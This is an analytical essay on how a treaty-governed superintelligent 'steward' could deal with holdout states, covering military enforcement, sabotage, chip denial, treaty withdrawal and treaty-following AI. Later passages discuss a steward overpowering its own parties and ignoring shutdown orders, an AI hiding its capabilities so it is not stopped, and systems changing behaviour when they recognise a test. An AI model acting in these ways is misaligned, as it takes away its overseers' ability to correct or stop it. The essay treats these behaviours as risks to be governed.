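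No coalition has ever tried collective military enforcement against a nuclear-armed permanent member of the UN Security Council. North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1991 had neither nuclear weapons nor a permanent seat. The coalition in Korea did fight one great power, China, but managed only a draw. China was then poor, had just finished a civil war and had no nuclear weapons. It also had no veto, because the government in Taiwan held China's seat. Sending troops against China today, or against a state that China had decided to protect, would be much harder than fighting it in Korea was.

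### The case that collective force works

A more hopeful observer could argue that collective enforcement can be useful even if it cannot defeat the strongest states. Without the coalitions, Kuwait and South Korea, now a rich democracy of about 50 million people, would probably not exist as independent states. The historian Jiyul Kim, whom the Wilson Center quotes, argues that the Korean coalition established "the enduring principle" that the UN has a military role in resolving conflicts.

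The Gulf War strengthens this argument by showing that the veto does not always paralyse the Council. After opposing each other for forty years, the United States and the Soviet Union both voted for war within four months of the invasion. If Washington and Beijing came to fear a rogue superintelligence more than they feared each other, they might agree just as quickly to stop a third country from building one. In 2026 Trump and Xi at least said that AI needed some common limits. The inspections in Iraq also show that outsiders who have first defeated a hostile country's army can find and dismantle its advanced weapons programme.

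This is a good argument about weak and medium-sized holdouts. It would justify some confidence that a united Council, given enough warning, could stop a country like the Iraq of 1990 from training a dangerous system. The main difficulty is time. The coalition needed five and a half months to assemble its forces in Saudi Arabia, and it could wait that long because Kuwait could still be liberated afterward, but a training run might finish before the first ships arrived.

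### If the steward had its own means of enforcement

A steward that could disable a data centre by itself would avoid several of these weaknesses. It could act within hours, without collecting troops from reluctant members or depending on an American general. A cyberattack might stop a project without killing anyone, and no foreign army would approach a frightened neighbour's border. The steward could also treat friends and enemies alike, which the Council has never done.

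The parties would first have to agree on what forces the steward may have. Talks on a similar question failed in 1947, when the great powers could not agree on how many ships and divisions each should lend to a UN force, even though each could veto its use. The steward's force would be permanent, and the parties might be unable to recall it. Each party would ask where the machines were, who could switch them off and whether another party had more influence over them. The Soviet Union worried that a UN force would consist mostly of American aircraft, and there would be a similar worry about a steward that relied mostly on American chips and code.

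Dependence on willing states has also served as a check on war. In 1991 Bush ended the war partly because his allies would have left the coalition if he had continued, and in 2003 several governments that had fought for Kuwait refused to join the invasion of Iraq. Their refusal did not prevent the invasion, but it showed other countries that the case for war was weak and made the war more expensive. A steward with its own forces would not face this check. A panel of outside experts reviewing its evidence would replace only part of it, because the experts would have no troops to withhold.

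Even with its own forces, the steward could provoke the kind of response China made in 1950. China's leaders decided that they could not accept an American army on the Yalu, even under the UN flag and despite Truman's promises that it would stop there. A great power that saw the steward extending its reach into an ally's territory would face a similar decision. It might believe the steward's promise to go no further, but only if it could check that the steward was keeping the promise and retaliate if it wasn't.

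## What happens if the steward cannot constrain the holdouts

Suppose the founding treaty has taken effect and the steward is running, but neither inducements nor force has brought in the last few states. How much that matters depends on what those states can do.

### Three holdouts

A country of five million people with a few hundred advanced chips could run a leading AI even though it could not train one. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The best freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If someone leaked a dangerous model, this country could run it. It could also host forbidden research by companies and scientists from party states. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in chips.

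The parties would probably tolerate a holdout that the steward cannot constrain and keep watching it. In time it would probably join, because it would depend on foreign AI that its suppliers could cut off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how American export controls spread from chips to AI models, until the government required a licence before Anthropic could supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner. A small state outside the treaty has no say in such decisions, and joining might give it one.

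A rich country with 100,000 advanced chips and a few hundred first-rate researchers is far more dangerous. If its leaders thought they could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped them, they might try. The parties would have little warning. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and a country that already had the buildings could start at once.

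Sabotage is the most likely outcome in this case. The country has no nuclear weapons to deter sabotage, the treaty's parties would be frightened, and corrupting a training run costs much less than a war. But sabotage may only delay the project. Afterward, the government would have a grievance and better security, and might seek a great power's protection. If the parties used the delay to offer it a share in controlling the steward, it might join the treaty instead.

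A nuclear-armed great power could build a rival superintelligence or attack the steward. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect politicians with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Nobody could dismiss it once a steward was running, and Rendall and colleagues think that either country might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

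Much would depend on whether the great power thought its nuclear weapons would still work. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the steward could not coerce this holdout, but the holdout would not need to fear conquest. If the holdout's generals thought the countermeasures would fail, they would want to act before the steward found their submarines.

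The holdout would most likely build a rival superintelligence, protected from attack by nuclear weapons, while each side spies on the other and sabotages what it can. War is less likely, though more likely than with a weaker holdout. It might well start over Taiwan, which China claims and which has the leading chip factories.

### Whether one uncontrolled project is enough

MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside a ban could cancel out the restraint of every state inside it. If five projects outside the treaty each have an independent one-in-ten chance of producing a superintelligence that escapes, the probability of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, however careful the treaty's parties are.

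A founder would reply that an aligned steward with a head start could contain such a system. If the steward contained nine escapes in ten, the chance of an uncontained one would fall to about 5%. Nobody knows the real containment rate, and there are several reasons to think it could be much lower.

The reply assumes that the steward keeps its lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that, past a certain point, a leader can hold its advantage indefinitely or widen it. This could happen through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. But rivals can shrink a lead by theft or sabotage, as *Against racing to AGI* points out. Finke puts America's present lead over China at about seven months, and a steward that started with only that lead would have to do a great deal in that time.

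The steward must also be able to defend people faster than the rival can attack them. Scher and colleagues think it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they expect a period when AI can attack these systems before anyone has finished securing them. Defense looks harder in biology, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. A steward might therefore defeat the rival system and still fail to save a large part of the population.

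The steward may also get little warning, because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. A holdout that made a similar discovery could become dangerous without buying any more chips.

Even a slow-growing rival might win if nobody stopped it. In the formal model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI that cares for people is at a disadvantage because it gives them resources that a misaligned AI would keep for its own goal. Suppose the steward starts with 99 times its rival's resources. If the steward's resources grow by 10% a year after it provides for people, and the rival provides for nobody and its resources grow by 15%, the rival catches up in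 about a century.

For the steward's penalties on misaligned AIs to work in the model, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must at least equal the share of resources that aligned AIs leave to humans. If that share is 30% and monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs, the penalty must take at least 60% of what the caught AIs have. A steward that has no access to a holdout's data centres, where the danger is, cannot impose any penalty there, so the condition fails.

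The steward also has to stay aligned during the contest. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI may not remain aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. A steward fighting for everyone's survival would be under pressure to drop anything that slowed it down, including consulting the treaty's parties.

The founder's reply is therefore fairly good if the holdout is a small state that is years behind, because the steward would have time to prepare and could recover from some mistakes. MIRI's claim is probably close to the truth if the holdout is a great power that is months behind.

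### How denying chips loses its effect

The parties can slow a holdout by refusing to sell it chips, but the same number of chips can do more each year. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 top chips unmonitored. If a dangerous training run takes 10,000 chips today, 16 chips could reach the same capability in the same time after just under six years at the slowest of these rates, or about nineteen months at the fastest.

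A holdout can also avoid a large training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers can train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, or let an existing model reason for longer. Adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computation its original training took.

Denying chips does little to stop the research behind these savings. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that rival states probably already have enough hardware to make such discoveries, so American export controls are unlikely to slow them much. It would help if the parties restricted research at home and stopped publishing results, because holdouts now learn a lot from the leading companies' papers. But the steward might itself discover far better methods, and a single leak would make them available to everyone.

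Chipmaking spreads more slowly. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. He is less confident about tracking existing stocks, because a state that expects restrictions may hoard chips and keep them at military sites it will not open to inspectors.

The steward would benefit from better algorithms too, so the parties might keep their lead over the holdout. But that lead would not make them safe, because a model that can design a pandemic pathogen is dangerous even if the steward is a thousand times more capable.

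### How holdouts can make parties leave

A holdout can damage the treaty without attacking anybody. MIRI expects that a party with its own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if it doubts that the steward can stop an outside project. Companies losing business to less careful firms abroad could pressure it to do the same.

One precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002. Finke recounts that President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, none of which were parties to it.

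Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw from a treaty, in narrow conditions, because of a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks that a non-party gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties could count as such a change. He recommends a four-month notice period for a treaty limiting AI, so that a party could leave in time to stay ahead of a holdout that had started building. The twelve-month period in MIRI's draft would give the other parties more time to respond, but a frightened government may ignore it.

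One departure can cause others. In the earlier example of ten states, six members stay in the treaty because any state that left would lose its trade with the other five. If one left out of fear, each of the remaining five would do slightly better by leaving, and the treaty would shrink to four members.

### Two plans that rely less on a governor

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states which understood the dangers of racing to build superintelligence would need little enforcement. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, racing could provoke a rival to attack. Losing control of the superintelligence would be disastrous for its makers too, and even success would give a handful of people enormous power over their own country.

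Katzke and Futerman therefore treat the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than 1/9, so even weak inspections could give each side enough confidence that the other will hold back. The prospect of war might provide any further confidence they need.

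The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to building alone. If a government values building alone at 12 instead, building is worth 1 + 11p, which is always more than holding back is worth. Some leaders will value it that highly because they expect to control what they build. Katzke and Futerman also concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a secret project harder to detect.

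Their argument is less reassuring for the steward's founders than for supporters of a ban, because it applies when all states hold back, and the founders have already built a superintelligence. A holdout that distrusts the steward sees it as a rival's superintelligence. In that position, the holdout gets a payoff of 0 if it holds back and 1 if it builds its own. Understanding the danger might make such a state race harder.

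Others would replace the single governor with deterrence among several sovereign powers. Under one plan, an international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few monitored sites and develop AI there. A minority of the member states, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off remotely. The sites would be far from cities, so that as a last resort a state could destroy them with missiles and kill few people.

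Governments that fear a steward should find this easier to accept, because they could still act if someone captured the organisation. But 30% of the members might also threaten to use the switch in an unrelated dispute, and only states with suitable missiles would have the final safeguard. The plan is weakest against holdouts, whose chips would have no such switch. Its supporters would warn these states in advance that responses would begin with trade restrictions and might end with strikes on data centres. They expect the warnings to persuade the states to negotiate. If the holdout is a nuclear power, a limited strike could lead to escalation if its leaders mistook it for the start of a wider attack.

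### A steward that no longer needs consent

A steward strong enough to overpower a nuclear-armed holdout could probably overpower the treaty's own parties as well. The parties could still vote to amend the treaty, give notice of withdrawal or order a shutdown, but none of these would take effect unless the steward complied. Whether a state had consented to the treaty would then make little difference to its position.

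Governments can foresee this. Finke observes that a global AI project could become powerful relative to any single member, so it is odd for a state to want to create one. The parties might also fail to notice that they had lost control. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, even an aligned AI would hide its capabilities if it valued continuing to run and expected people to stop it.

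*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that a state should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, so rivals have good reason to agree to share power while they do not know who will win. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason. Any promise to holdouts therefore has to be part of the steward's design before it starts operating, because later they will have little to offer in return.

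A well-made steward might keep to its limits anyway. Its subjects would then depend on its character, as people under a good king do, and would have no remedy if they had misjudged it.

### AI built to obey treaties

One way to build in such promises is to make an AI that refuses to break a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes this for AI agents that work for governments. Before acting, the agent would look for clauses its plan might breach, work out what they mean and estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was too high, it would refuse, even if its own government had ordered it to act.

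A steward built this way might not stop at a holdout's border, because the agents in the proposal obey a designated treaty, not international law as a whole. If the founding treaty did not mention outsiders, a steward that followed it perfectly could break into a holdout's computers, since the rules against this are in the UN Charter and customary law. The founders would need to write protection for holdouts into the treaty and stop the parties from deleting it later, because the steward would obey the amended text. They could prevent deletion by giving holdouts a right under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention and stating that it is irrevocable.

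Telling the steward to obey customary law as well would be riskier than it sounds. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary law. The models explained the correct method and gave plausible answers, but instead of using that method they had searched the literature generally and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. Models have improved since, but that makes a different problem worse, because a very capable AI could defend a breach with legal reasoning so sophisticated that no human lawyer could find the flaw.

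For this reason, *Treaty-Following AI* proposes leaving the final interpretation to independent human experts and having the law treat an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it. Both ideas are suitable for a steward. If the founding treaty made the parties jointly responsible for whatever the steward did abroad, a holdout could at least hold their governments to account. These measures would not restrain a steward that had only pretended to accept the treaty during testing. Researchers have already found AI systems adjusting their behaviour when they recognise a test.

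### Making the problem smaller

The easiest way for the founders to reduce the danger from holdouts is to limit the steward's power over them. The steward might be allowed to act in those states only against a few grave dangers, such as an uncontrolled superintelligence or an engineered pandemic, and have no power over their taxes, trade or speech. A government with less to fear from the steward has less reason to build a rival. But holdouts have to believe the limit. China, for example, entered the Korean War despite American promises to stop at its border. The limit would also prevent the steward from stopping a massacre inside a holdout.

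If the treaty stayed open to new members, most small states would probably join eventually. To bring in a great power, it would have to offer a share of control as well as the steward's services, and the terms could not get worse over time. Worsening them each year may work on a state that is only bargaining, but a frightened state would conclude that it had missed its best chance.

Nozick thought that people who forbid others' risky activities owe them compensation. Holdouts will doubt that they will be compensated if it depends on the goodwill of a coalition that nobody can sue. The parties could pay into a fund before the steward starts operating and let a court outside their control decide claims.

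The most effective way to deal with the holdouts that matter most would be to forbid anyone to activate the steward until every state able to build a rival within two years had joined the treaty. Each of those states would then have a veto, and the list would grow as chips and algorithms improved, so founders who waited too long might never start. If they could not meet this condition, they could fall back on a ban with inspections, which the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* favour anyway. They would lose the benefits of a steward but avoid activating one while a hostile nuclear power remained outside the treaty.

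Holdouts will not trust a review body that the treaty's parties appoint. A panel that includes outside experts would reassure them more if it could stop the steward as well as examine its evidence. Votes from a third of the members might be enough to suspend an operation. A government with something to hide would use that power to delay the steward, so no member should vote on a case about their own country.
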